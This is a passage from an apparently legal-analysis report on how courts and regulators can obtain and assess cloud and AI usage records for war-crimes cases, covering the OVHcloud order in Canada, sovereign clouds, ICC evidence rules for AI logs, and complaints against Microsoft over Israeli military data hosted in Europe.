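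On 25 September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey of the Ontario Court of Justice upheld the order against both companies. *What digital sovereignty?* summarises her reasons:

- The Canadian subsidiary had enough control over the data, because it could have it preserved and had helped police obtain foreign data before.
- The French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, since OVHcloud runs data centres there and its website presents it as one global business.
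- The French statute applied, but France enforced it so rarely that the company faced little real risk.
- The police could choose a production order even though mutual legal assistance was available.
- Canada's national security interest outweighed respect for French law.

The idea of a virtual presence comes from *Brecknell* (2018), a British Columbia case about the classified advertising site Craigslist. According to the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, Alberta's appeal court followed it in *Love*, a case about Facebook data stored in the United States. *What digital sovereignty?* objects that Craigslist had promised to obey a Canadian order and Facebook had voluntarily complied with one, while OVHcloud's parent company did neither.

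The blog post also argues that the subsidiary's earlier help showed cooperation rather than control. The subsidiary had supplied subscriber information for an address in Germany, where no blocking law prevented it from doing so. If courts treat such help as proof of control, subsidiaries have a reason to stop helping police informally. That would also hurt war crimes investigators, who often depend on voluntary help.

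The judge had some reason not to give France a veto. If every blocking statute defeated a foreign order, a provider could choose a country whose law would keep its customers' records from investigators. But that concern was weak here, because the data was safe and France had offered to supply it. Her reasoning would be more persuasive if the government with the blocking statute were protecting suspects.

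In October 2025 OVHcloud asked the Ontario Superior Court of Justice to review the ruling and suspend the order, which required the data by 27 October. In a statement on 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstructing justice. It did not mention the outcome of the review. Failing to comply without a "lawful excuse" carries a fine of up to 250,000 Canadian dollars, up to six months in prison for an individual, or both. OVHcloud may argue that French law gave it such an excuse. The company says it acted in good faith and will contest the charges. It says it still wants Canada to obtain the data through the treaty, which French authorities have said would take weeks.

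A Canadian court showed more respect for foreign law in a civil case. Fasken's *International Comity Prevails* (2024), written by lawyers for the carmaker BMW, reports that an Ontario appeal court let the company black out irrelevant personal data to comply with the GDPR. This compromise was much easier because the other side still got the relevant information.

Canada's Bill C-22, which had not become law by 1 December 2026, would let a judge authorise police to ask a foreign telecoms or online service provider for subscriber information and transmission data, according to the text published by the Parliament of Canada. The request would leave the provider free to follow its own country's law. *Menacé de devoir surveiller ses utilisateurs* (Claessens, 2026) reports that Windscribe, a Canadian company that sells private internet connections, may leave Canada because the bill could force it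 to keep users' connection data.

### Whether sovereign clouds keep data from US orders

Providers sell "sovereign cloud" products to customers worried about foreign governments. The term has no fixed legal meaning and can refer to an American company's data centre with local staff or to a service that a separate European company owns and runs. Either kind keeps data from a US court only if the provider does not control the data, because the CLOUD Act applies wherever the data is stored.

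| Product | Could a US court order the American company to produce the data? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary European data centre of an American company | Yes, if the company can retrieve the data |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which AWS opened in Germany in January 2026 with German subsidiaries and EU-based staff | Possibly, since the American parent owns the subsidiaries |
| S3NS, a subsidiary of the French company Thales that sells a cloud based on Google's technology | Probably not, if Google has no access to customers' data |
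| A European provider with its own technology | There is no American parent to order, but a US court may have jurisdiction over the provider itself |

AWS says that its sovereign cloud can operate independently of its other regions and that only EU residents run it. These measures would help AWS argue that its American staff cannot retrieve the data. But US courts often find that a company controls documents held by its subsidiary, particularly if it can demand them in the ordinary course of business. A judge might ask whether the parent could replace the subsidiary's managers or use a software update to gain access. No US court appears to have published a ruling on whether a parent company controls data in a sovereign cloud. Encrypting the data with keys that only the customer holds would make a bigger practical difference.

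In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the legal affairs director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened.

France's strictest cloud certification, SecNumCloud, requires providers to have their headquarters in the EU and caps non-EU shareholders' ownership at 24% individually and 39% jointly. These rules make it harder for a US court to obtain data through a parent company, but they do not remove a US court's jurisdiction over a certified provider that does substantial business of its own in the United States.

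Canada has adopted a similar definition for companies in a programme that subsidises access to computing power for AI. The provider must be incorporated in Canada, have "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", and keep both its computing infrastructure and the data in the country (Geist, 2026, *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*). Geist argues that this falls short of the government's own standard for data sovereignty. A Canadian company could meet all four conditions and still do enough business in the United States for an American court to order it to produce data.

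Governments could instead limit each other's powers by agreement. Geist (2026), in *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*, criticises the EU's conditions for Canadian cloud companies by imagining that the United States had imposed them on Canada. In this scenario, Canadian police could not use powers over cloud providers that conflicted with American rules on government access. A similar condition in an agreement with the EU might have stopped the order against OVHcloud.

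A sovereign cloud mostly changes which country an atrocity investigator has to ask for records. If the army in the invented example used a sovereign cloud in the Netherlands, a Dutch prosecutor could still order the operator to produce any data it could access, unless state immunity applied. If the cloud was in the army's own country, that country's government would control access to the prompts. A US court could still order an American company that licensed the software to produce its own business records.

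## How usage records are tested as evidence at the International Criminal Court

ICC judges have to decide whether AI usage records are genuine and what they prove. The court has few technical rules about evidence, and its judges have readily accepted data that companies supplied through official channels. Prosecutors will probably find it harder to prove who typed a prompt, what that person understood from the answer and whether anyone acted on it.

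### What judges can consider

The Rome Statute doesn't limit the kinds of evidence that can prove a crime. Under Article 69(4), judges may rule on whether an item is relevant or admissible, taking into account its probative value (how strongly it supports a disputed fact) and any prejudice to a fair trial. The analyst's question about the schoolteacher is plainly relevant, but a printout of the model's answers with no dates or account names would have little probative value. If the prosecutor gave the defence 40,000 prompts a week before trial, using them could be unfair.

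Judges can rule on each item of evidence when a party submits it, or wait until they decide whether the accused is guilty. The ICC's Appeals Chamber allowed both methods in its main case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, according to the Case Matrix Network. Trial judges now generally wait, which saves time. But a defence lawyer may not learn until the verdict how much weight the judges gave a usage log.

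### Leaked and unlawfully obtained records

Article 69(7) requires judges to exclude evidence obtained by violating the Statute or internationally recognised human rights, but only if the violation casts substantial doubt on the evidence's reliability or using the evidence would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. The party seeking exclusion must prove this, as ICC judges confirmed in 2021 in *Al Hassan*, a case from Mali.

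A whistleblower who copies the army's prompts may break an employment contract or a secrecy law, but neither breach is enough to exclude the prompts from evidence. The defence could argue that the leak violated an officer's right to privacy, but that would probably fail too, judging by *Bemba et al.*, in which the court tried Bemba and four associates for corruptly influencing witnesses. Prosecutors relied on Western Union's records of money transfers, which Austrian authorities had obtained for them. An Austrian appeal court later ruled that the orders for those records were unlawful. In July 2016 the ICC judges accepted that this had violated the right to privacy, but they still refused to exclude the records.

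How investigators deal with a source can weaken their position. The ICC's *The Prosecutor v. Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman ("Ali Kushayb")* (2023) involved a video that an unknown intermediary had sent to the Office of the Prosecutor (OTP). In it, the suspect gave his name and said his nickname was "Kushayb", which his lawyers later disputed. They argued that investigators had in effect questioned him without first telling him his rights. Most of the appeals judges disagreed, because the intermediary had come forward voluntarily and the investigators had only asked him to confirm that he was in contact with the suspect. But the trial judges had been concerned about gaps in the OTP's records, which included no note of the first phone call.

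An investigator who hears from a provider's employee should record every contact. Asking the employee to copy more files is riskier, because judges might then treat the employee as working for the Office of the Prosecutor.

It may be harder to prove that a leaked file is genuine, because a prompt is only text and anyone can type one. In 2015 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon refused to admit two supposed American diplomatic cables from the WikiLeaks website because nobody had shown that they were authentic.

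### Four cases involving digital evidence

The ICC's early cases give little guidance. In 2016 it convicted Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi of destroying religious and historic buildings in Timbuktu. Prosecutors had videos of the destruction, but McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026) point out in *New evidence, new challenges* that he pleaded guilty, so his lawyers never challenged the videos. In *Bemba et al.*, prosecutors submitted four photographs from Facebook. Heinze (2025) reports in *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona* that the judges did not discuss the photographs when they dealt with the documents or in the trial judgment.

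The judgment of 24 July 2025 against Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona is much more useful. The judges convicted both men of war crimes and crimes against humanity by the Anti-Balaka, a militia movement in the Central African Republic. The evidence included about 943 items related to Facebook and 104 related to phone records (Irving and Rewald, 2025, *Digital Evidence Before the ICC*). Some were private messages. Irish authorities were among those that obtained the companies' data for the court, so the Office of the Prosecutor has already used the route through Ireland that it might try when seeking an army's AI prompts.

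The judges accepted the Facebook material as authentic without hearing from a Facebook employee. They assessed the material case by case, rather than presuming, as the defence wanted, that every message was misinformation until someone proved otherwise. They generally presumed phone records to be reliable, because phone companies create them automatically in the ordinary course of business and need them to be accurate. The defence can rebut this presumption with specific examples of irregularities. Ngaïssona's lawyers found wrong time stamps and inconsistent formatting in a collection of his Yahoo emails, but the judges decided that these errors did not make the whole collection unreliable.

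They were much more cautious about what the records proved.

| Record in the case | What it could not prove alone | Closest AI record |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook messages and posts | Who wrote them | Prompts |
| Network addresses from Facebook | Where the user was | Network addresses in the provider's log |
| Phone records | Who was using the phone, or whether two particular people spoke | Account names and log-in times |

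If later judges follow this reasoning, they may presume that an AI provider's billing and usage logs are reliable because they resemble phone records. The model's answers need different treatment, because a log can reliably show that the model called the teacher a fighter without being evidence that he was one.

Commentators disagree about the judges' method. Irving and Rewald hope the judgment will serve as a template, because the judges explained in detail how they assessed these records. Heinze praises the treatment of digital evidence but warns that the judges' "holistic" assessment of nearly 20,000 exhibits risks becoming a black box. If judges decide together whether a log is genuine, reliable and persuasive, a defence lawyer cannot easily tell which finding to attack. Heinze's concern would be greater for AI records, because the lawyer might also be unable to examine how the model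 produced its answer.

On 6 October 2025 the court convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman of 27 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity in Darfur. He later received a 20-year sentence, and his appeal against the conviction was still pending when the ICC announced the sentence. McDermott and colleagues report that the trial judges declined to rely on a Facebook expert because lawyers had cross-examined him on material that nobody had properly introduced. A party that wants an engineer to explain an AI log should therefore submit the log first.

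### Interviews with the judges

McDermott and colleagues interviewed 12 ICC judges between October 2022 and March 2025, all anonymously. Eleven were serving, a large share of the court's usual 18, and one had recently retired. Two of the researchers separately sorted the answers into themes and then compared results.

The judges generally thought the benefits of evidence from people's personal devices outweighed its risks. They valued it as a real-time record that could reduce the need for witnesses, but worried about its volume, bias and manipulation. Nine of the 12 had heard of deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio made with AI. They did not expect lawyers to defeat genuine evidence merely by suggesting it might be fake. One judge said the test was "reasonable doubt", not "all doubt". Only one judge wanted new rules on admissibility.

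The judges expect lawyers to check their own evidence and challenge the other side's. One judge thought the party relying on an item must always prove it is authentic, but another thought this would waste time unless someone had raised a doubt.

The study is only indirect evidence of how judges would treat AI logs, because it concerned material recorded by ordinary people, which the researchers distinguish from computer-generated records. Ten judges gave video as an example and only two mentioned text. The interviews also ended before the Yekatom and Ngaïssona judgment. Still, the judges' reliance on lawyers to find problems could be risky with AI logs, since a defence team without a technical expert might not notice that a log was incomplete.

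### Showing that a log is genuine

The ICC's e-Court Protocol sets the format in which parties register and exchange electronic evidence. Each item has a unique number, such as DAR-OTP-0216-0119 for the video in the Abd-Al-Rahman case, where "DAR" stands for Darfur and "OTP" for the prosecutor's office. The protocol also calls for details such as the item's date, author, source and chain of custody (a chronological record of everyone who has held it). These details help judges assess an item but do not prove that it is authentic.

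A hash can show whether anyone has changed a file. It is a string of characters that a computer calculates from the file's contents, and altering a single comma produces a different string. If the provider calculates a hash when it exports the army's log, and the OTP gets the same result after the file has passed through the Irish police, nobody has altered the file in between. But the hash cannot reveal a change made before the export, or show that the provider exported everything.

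A provider can also supply a certificate, in which an employee explains how the company's systems create and store the records. American courts often accept certificates in place of testimony about routine business records. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), however, a US appeals court held that Facebook's certificate was not enough to authenticate a user's chats, because it could not establish who had written them. The ICC doesn't require a certificate, but a good one could prevent arguments about an AI log if it explained:

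- the time zone and the meaning of each field;
- which model version produced the answer;
- whether the log includes the customer's standing instructions;
- which entries the provider had already deleted.

Prosecutors will usually turn thousands of log entries into a timeline that judges can read, and they must also prove that the timeline is accurate. The Leiden Guidelines on digital evidence in international courts call for expert witnesses to show that tables made from phone records are reliable.

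If the provider has deleted a prompt that somebody leaked, its billing records might still help authenticate the leaked copy. An expert could split the leaked text into tokens the same way the model did and count them. If the count matched the one in the provider's log for the minute when the prompt was supposedly sent, the leak would be much more credible.

### One log entry

Suppose the OTP obtains the provider's record of the analyst's question about the schoolteacher.

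| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 28 February, 19:14:07 UTC |
| Account | analyst-3 |
| Network address | The defence ministry's gateway |
| Device | A laptop identifier sent by the unit's software |
| Model | The version released in January |
| Tokens | 2,610 in, 13 out |
| Prompt | The transcript of a phone call, then "Is this man a fighter?" |
| Output | "Probably. He mentions five children at home." |

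The army's report puts the strike on the teacher's house at 20:50 that evening. If the report uses UTC, the strike came 96 minutes after the question. If it uses local time, two hours ahead of UTC, the teacher had already been dead for 24 minutes when the analyst asked about him. The prosecutor has to establish which time zone the report uses before drawing any conclusion about what the army knew.

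If the strike did come after the question, the prosecutor still has to connect the account to a device, the device to a person, and that person to the decision to strike. The person's conduct must also fit Article 25, on individual responsibility, or Article 28, on commanders. Article 30 sets the general rule on intent and knowledge.

| What the prosecutor must prove | Possible evidence | Why it matters in law |
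|---|---|---|
| The account was used on a particular laptop | The identifier, the army's equipment list and the ministry's network logs | Connects the prompt to the unit, but not yet to anyone the court can convict |
| A particular analyst was using the laptop | Duty rosters, door-pass records and colleagues' testimony | Article 25: this person's contribution |
| The analyst read and understood the answer | A follow-up question, or a message passing the answer on | Article 30: knowledge |
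| An officer received the answer and ordered the strike | The strike order, radio recordings and testimony | Articles 25 and 30: ordering or committing a crime with intent and knowledge |
| A commander knew or should have known of such crimes and failed to act | Error reports, briefings and disciplinary files | Article 28: command responsibility |

Identifying the analyst may be the hardest part. In the case against Yekatom and Ngaïssona, the judges gave Facebook exchanges little weight without a statement from a participant, an author or someone else who knew about the contents. One participant in a Facebook conversation can testify against another, but the only human participant in a conversation with an AI model may be the suspect, who has a right to remain silent. The prosecutor would then need testimony from a colleague who watched the analyst type or an officer who received the answer.

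Showing that the words appeared on a screen is not enough to prove knowledge. Under Article 30, a person knows of a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which ICC judges interpret as virtual certainty. Heinze reports that the judges found Ngaïssona was virtually certain that attacks on Muslim civilians would lead to killings and forced displacement. They did not find the same for rape, so they did not convict him of the rapes. A prosecutor has to prove knowledge separately for each crime, so an officer's prompt about bombing a house would not show that the officer knew soldiers were torturing prisoners.

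The mention of five children matters most for a charge of causing clearly excessive civilian harm. The Rome Statute makes this a crime only in an international armed conflict, such as a war between states. Judges have to assess the attacker's decision on the information available at the time, some of which the log records. But if the unit's software sent the officer only the word "Probably", the log shows only what the analyst could have known about the children and doesn't establish what the officer knew.

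The officer could be guilty of ordering the crime under Article 25(3)(b), or of committing it through another person under Article 25(3)(a). The second charge is possible even if that other person is innocent, such as a pilot who believed the house was a military headquarters. The analyst would more likely be charged with assisting the crime under Article 25(3)(c), or with contributing to a group's crime under Article 25(3)(d). Heinze argues that the judges in the Yekatom and Ngaïssona case applied the rule on assistance so loosely that almost any contribution could qualify. If other judges do the same, one answer from the model might be enough to count as assistance, although the prosecutor would still have to prove the analyst's state of mind.

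For the commander, a single log entry is weak evidence. A series of complaints about mistaken identities would be more useful.

### Problems peculiar to AI records

An AI model can give different answers to the same question, because its software usually chooses each word partly at random. If the provider stored the prompt but not the output, an expert could rerun the prompt 100 times. If the output was "fighter" 83 times, that would show that the model tended to give that answer, but not which answer the analyst read on 28 February.

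The expert also needs the version of the model that answered the original prompts. Providers regularly withdraw old versions, and a newer one may answer differently. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the models it has released for at least as long as the company exists, but this does not guarantee a court access to them. An investigator who requests prompts should therefore also ask the provider to keep that version and its settings.

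A log may also omit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a customer's software adds to every question. If those instructions told the model to treat every man under 50 as a fighter unless the transcript proved otherwise, "Probably" would mean very little, and whoever wrote them might be more responsible than the analyst. Token counts can reveal such an omission. The log entry records 2,610 input tokens, so if the visible prompt contains only 1,900, the other 710 probably came from instructions or documents missing from the log.

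Even a complete log records only the model's advice, not whether anyone followed it. The officer may have ignored the model and relied on an informer. Comparing many log entries with many strikes is one way to test this. If the army bombed 190 of the 200 people the model ranked highest, each within a day of being ranked, it would be hard to argue that officers ignored the rankings. But the pattern would not prove why they chose the teacher's house.

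The *Position Paper* that the court's bar association (ICCBA) published in May 2025 raised some of these problems in response to the OTP's draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes. It called for more guidance on Articles 25 and 28 where opaque AI systems influence human decisions, and for the OTP to consider when it could infer knowledge from a tool that worked as designed, even if nobody could fully predict its answers. An officer who knew that the model often mistook civilians for fighters might not foresee the error about the teacher, but could be virtually certain that a long list of targets included civilians.

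### Disclosure and confidential leads

Article 67(2) requires the prosecutor to disclose evidence that tends to show the accused is innocent, reduces their guilt or undermines the prosecution's case. This would include a log showing that the officer rejected the model's ranking. The court's rules also let the defence inspect material that is important for preparing its case. If the prosecutor obtained the unit's whole account, that material could include thousands of prompts and a town's private phone calls, with some details blacked out to protect people.

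One judge told McDermott and colleagues that defence teams might lack the resources to review large collections of videos, and AI logs could pose the same problem. The defence might also want to test the model itself. A suspect in custody can ask the judges to seek a state's cooperation under Article 57(3)(b), but that state would still need power over the provider.

A provider might offer its logs only if the OTP keeps them confidential. Article 54(3)(e) allows the prosecutor to agree to this, but solely to generate new evidence. For example, investigators could learn the analyst's name from a confidential log, then interview the analyst or ask Ireland for an official copy. The OTP cannot use the confidential copy at trial unless the provider consents. Even then, Rule 82 prevents the judges from ordering the provider to supply more evidence or calling its staff as witnesses to obtain it.

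Confidentiality agreements nearly ended the ICC's first trial, in which Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, was charged with recruiting and using child soldiers. The Office of the Prosecutor (OTP) had collected more than 200 documents under such agreements, mostly with the United Nations. Some of the documents might have helped Lubanga's defence, but the OTP could not show them to his lawyers or even to the judges. In June 2008 the judges halted the case because they could not guarantee a fair trial, and criticised the OTP for routinely using Article 54(3)(e) to gather evidence. They allowed the case to continue in November, after the information providers had agreed to let the judges see the documents. The court convicted Lubanga in 2012.

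An AI provider's logs could create the same conflict if they contained both the analyst's question and the officer's rejection of the ranking. Before accepting the logs, the OTP should get the provider's written agreement that the judges may see everything, and ask which parts the provider would let the defence see. The OTP should also request the same logs through a state as soon as possible, while the provider still has them.

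## Applying the routes to one case: the Israeli military's use of Microsoft Azure

In August 2025, journalists reported that Israeli military intelligence kept a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, mostly in the Netherlands. Within days, the army reportedly moved the archive out of the EU. Microsoft still has business records about the account, and authorities in several countries might be able to compel it to produce them. But the only official bodies publicly known to have been asked to act are the Irish and Dutch data protection regulators.

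South Africa has accused Israel at the International Court of Justice of committing genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. In November 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity. Both men reject the allegations. Records showing how the army chose its targets could matter in either court.

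### What the journalists reported

The Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published their joint investigation on 6 August 2025. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. It reports that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, won Microsoft's support in late 2021 for a separate, customised area of Azure. Several Israeli sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

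According to the leaked documents, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The figure in hours is converted from the storage volume and is not a count of recordings. The documents also do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, one of dozens of Israeli army units that buy cloud services from Microsoft. The Irish news site The Journal reports that about 1% of the data was held in Ireland.

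Three intelligence sources told the reporters that the army had used the archive to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza and often as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. *When Data Retention Kills Civilians* (Katsoni, 2026) describes the link to unlawful detentions and civilian deaths as revealed by journalists. A criminal court would want evidence beyond anonymous accounts, such as a log showing that an officer opened a particular recording before a particular strike.

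Microsoft told the reporters that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity and that it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military said it works with companies under legally supervised agreements and follows international law. After publication, the military added that Microsoft was not helping it with "the storage or processing of data" and had not done so before, a claim that is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

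Years earlier, Israel's justice and finance ministries had feared that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over data suspected of being used to violate human rights, according to +972 Magazine. In a 2022 opinion, the justice ministry named France and Germany as countries whose supply chain laws might lead to orders restricting services to Israel.

The table gives the main dates. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) is a campaign group that later complained to the Irish regulator.

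| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, meets Unit 8200's commander | The reporters; Microsoft says Nadella attended for 10 minutes |
| May 2025 | Microsoft reports no evidence that its technology harmed people in Gaza | Microsoft |
| July 2025 | Dutch servers hold 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data | The Guardian, citing leaked documents |
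| 7 August 2025 | The army starts moving data out of Europe | The ICCL, citing whistleblowers; Microsoft confirms a transfer in August |
| 15 August 2025 | Microsoft announces a second review | Microsoft |
| 25 September 2025 | Microsoft reports evidence of Dutch storage and AI use, and disables some services | Microsoft |
| 4 June 2026 | Microsoft publishes its final summary | Microsoft |

### What Microsoft examined

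For its first review, Microsoft and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In its May 2025 statement, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged two gaps. The company cannot see how customers use its software on their own machines, and it cannot see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. (Google and Amazon supply Israel's government cloud under Project Nimbus.)

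Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for the second review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff that reviewers had examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the ministry's content. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

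DutchNews.nl's *Israel used Microsoft’s Dutch data centre for mass surveillance* (2025) reported that Smith had admitted the army used the data centre for mass surveillance. That goes further than Smith's message, which confirmed the storage and the use of AI but did not describe the contents of the files. Microsoft had not opened the files, and it has not publicly found that anyone used the data to choose targets.

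The two reviews reached different conclusions partly because the second had more information. By August the reviewers had the name of a unit, a country and a type of data. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. An investigator should therefore give little weight to a company's statement that it found nothing, unless the company also explains what it searched for and where.

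Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that Covington's factual findings "remain the same". It devotes only a few paragraphs to them and gives no storage volumes, transfer dates or employee names. It reveals that Microsoft let the ministry submit information to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms.

Microsoft also promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that the company will change how it oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments. That could matter to investigators because an employee with an Israeli clearance might know what the archive contained but be unable to tell managers in the United States.

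Lawyers directed both the August review and the earlier internal one, so Microsoft could claim legal privilege over their reports and interview notes. Its claim over the invoices and emails the lawyers read would be much weaker, because those documents existed before the lawyers were involved.

### The complaint in Ireland

The ICCL and the campaign group Ekō complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 3 December 2025. Law Society Gazette's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft* (2025) reports that the ICCL represents Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, and EU citizens and residents who often communicate with people there. According to Irish Legal News' *Irish data watchdog urged to investigate Microsoft’s work for IDF*, the complaint alleges that Microsoft Ireland's processing facilitated war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped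 Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports that the complainants asked the regulator to investigate and to stop any unlawful processing.

The complaint's most specific claim is that Microsoft greatly increased the ministry's storage quotas, which limit how much data can enter or leave an account at once, so that the ministry could move huge surveillance files from Europe to Israel. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* reports that whistleblowers supplied screenshots from Microsoft's internal systems that purportedly show this. The ICCL says the transfer began on 7 August, the day after the investigation appeared, and that Microsoft opened its own review only after the data had been moved. It accuses the company of "effectively concealing evidence" from European authorities.

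The claim about quotas is plausible given the volume. If all 11,500 terabytes left between 7 and 15 August, the army moved more than 1,400 terabytes a day. But nobody has published how much it moved, and the screenshots are not public. Even if genuine, the screenshots may not show whether the employee who raised the quotas knew what the files were or treated the request as routine.

Microsoft replied that customers own their data and that moving it was "their choice". It said the transfer "in no way impeded our investigation". That may well be true, since Microsoft had ruled out opening the files, but it does not address the ICCL's complaint that the transfer impeded other people's investigations. Israel's defence ministry declined to comment.

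The regulator confirmed on 4 December 2025 that the complaint was "currently under assessment", according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft slapped with EU complaint over alleged storage of Israeli surveillance data*. It appears to have announced neither a formal inquiry nor a decision by early December 2026. In February, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced its inquiry into X over sexualised AI images the day after notifying the company.

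An earlier case against Microsoft suggests how slow the process can be. A user whose account Microsoft had locked asked for his data in August 2020 and complained to Norway's regulator that November. Microsoft permanently deleted the data on 28 February 2021 under its standard retention policy (Data Protection Commission, 2026), and Norway passed the complaint to Ireland 10 days later. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited*, the formal inquiry began in May 2023 and the decision was made in September 2025.

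### What a regulator can order

Article 58 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives every national regulator the same basic powers over both controllers, such as a customer that uploads recordings, and processors, such as its cloud provider.

| Power under Article 58 | Possible use in this case |
|---|---|
| Demand information | Ask who requested the higher quotas, who approved them and why |
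| Obtain access to personal data | Examine any recordings still on European servers |
| Enter premises and inspect equipment, following national procedure | Inspect the Dutch data centre |
| Order changes to processing, or restrict or ban it | Stop Microsoft from hosting particular data |
| Order erasure | Make Microsoft delete unlawfully collected recordings |
| Suspend transfers outside the EU | Keep the recordings in the Netherlands |

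Erasure would protect the people whose calls the army recorded, but it could also destroy evidence of crimes against them. A regulator considering an erasure order should first ask prosecutors whether they need a copy of the files. In the meantime, the regulator could restrict processing so that Microsoft keeps the files but the army cannot use them.

Suspending transfers might have kept the archive in Europe, but regulators seldom act that fast. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions, ordered the European Commission to suspend some data flows to Microsoft outside the EU (EDPS, 2024). The order took effect nine months later. It was made under a separate regulation and excluded countries whose data protection the EU recognises as adequate. The EU has recognised Israel's since 2011 and confirmed this in January 2024, so an order to stop transfers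 there would face an obvious legal objection. The ICCL could respond that this recognition does not make the original collection of the calls lawful.

Ireland's regulator can use a faster procedure to ask the High Court to suspend processing urgently. It did so in August 2024 to stop X from training its AI model Grok on some European users' posts. Companies can challenge the regulator's orders, and The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) shows that even a ban accompanying a €530 million fine may not be final.

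### Whether the GDPR covers a foreign army

The GDPR applies to a processor's activities through an office in the EU, wherever the people whose data it handles live. If Microsoft Ireland was responsible for hosting the recordings, as the ICCL says, it had duties under the regulation even though the callers were in Gaza. The army's position is different because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in 2019 guidelines that a foreign organisation does not become subject to the whole GDPR merely by hiring a European processor.

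Article 3(2) offers another argument because it covers foreign organisations that monitor what people do inside the EU. If Unit 8200 recorded a woman in Cork talking to her cousin in Gaza, the ICCL could argue that the army was monitoring her. This may be why the group also represents EU residents.

The GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, including member states' own national security work. In *Schrems II* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's commercial transfer of data remains under the GDPR even if a foreign government might use the data for security purposes. Microsoft could argue that the case concerned data Facebook had collected from its own users, not calls that an army had intercepted.

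Israel would also claim state immunity against any order addressed to its army, so the regulator's realistic target is Microsoft. But a processor has narrower duties than a controller. The processor must keep data secure, follow the customer's instructions and warn the customer if an instruction appears to break data protection law. Only the controller needs a lawful reason to record the calls.

The quota claim also matters legally, because the GDPR treats a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing as a controller. The ICCL argues that Microsoft "had control" over whether so much data could leave so quickly. Raising a technical limit at a customer's request probably isn't enough to make Microsoft a controller, because cloud companies do it routinely and the army decided why to keep the calls. Evidence that Microsoft staff knew what the files contained and helped plan the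 transfer would strengthen the argument.

### The Dutch request over the Al Munasseq app

On 7 December 2026 Ekō and a Dutch organisation, The Rights Forum, asked the Dutch regulator to act against Microsoft over a different Israeli system, the Al Munasseq app, which Palestinians in the West Bank use to request permits to work, travel or get medical care. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reports that applicants submit fingerprints and photographs, and that permit holders must send a selfie with their location switched on to prove they have returned. The Irish complaint had already mentioned the system.

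A whistleblower inside Microsoft supplied internal documents that, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026), link the app to data at Microsoft's site in Middenmeer, north of Amsterdam. Amnesty International's technical team examined the material and concluded that Microsoft's cloud services in the Netherlands handle many of the app's functions, including monitoring and authentication. Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* reports a further allegation that the app collects more personal data than it needs and shares it with Israeli intelligence.

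There is stronger evidence about where the app runs than about how Israel uses it. Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026) reports that a technical review found the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking. The human rights groups accusing Microsoft describe this as a high-risk capability, not proven use.

Microsoft said it takes the allegations seriously and will answer regulators' questions, but that for data protection reasons it does not monitor customers' workloads. The Israeli defence ministry unit that operates the app said that using it is "entirely voluntary", that it improves services for Palestinians, and that they can get the same services in other ways.

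The groups argue that the Dutch regulator has direct jurisdiction because the GDPR gives biometric data extra protection. That protection affects whether the processing is lawful, not which country's regulator leads the case. The Irish regulator normally leads cases involving Microsoft because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland. The Dutch regulator could still take temporary measures of up to three months in an emergency. If the groups qualify as interested parties under Dutch administrative law, they can also insist on a decision and challenge a refusal in court.

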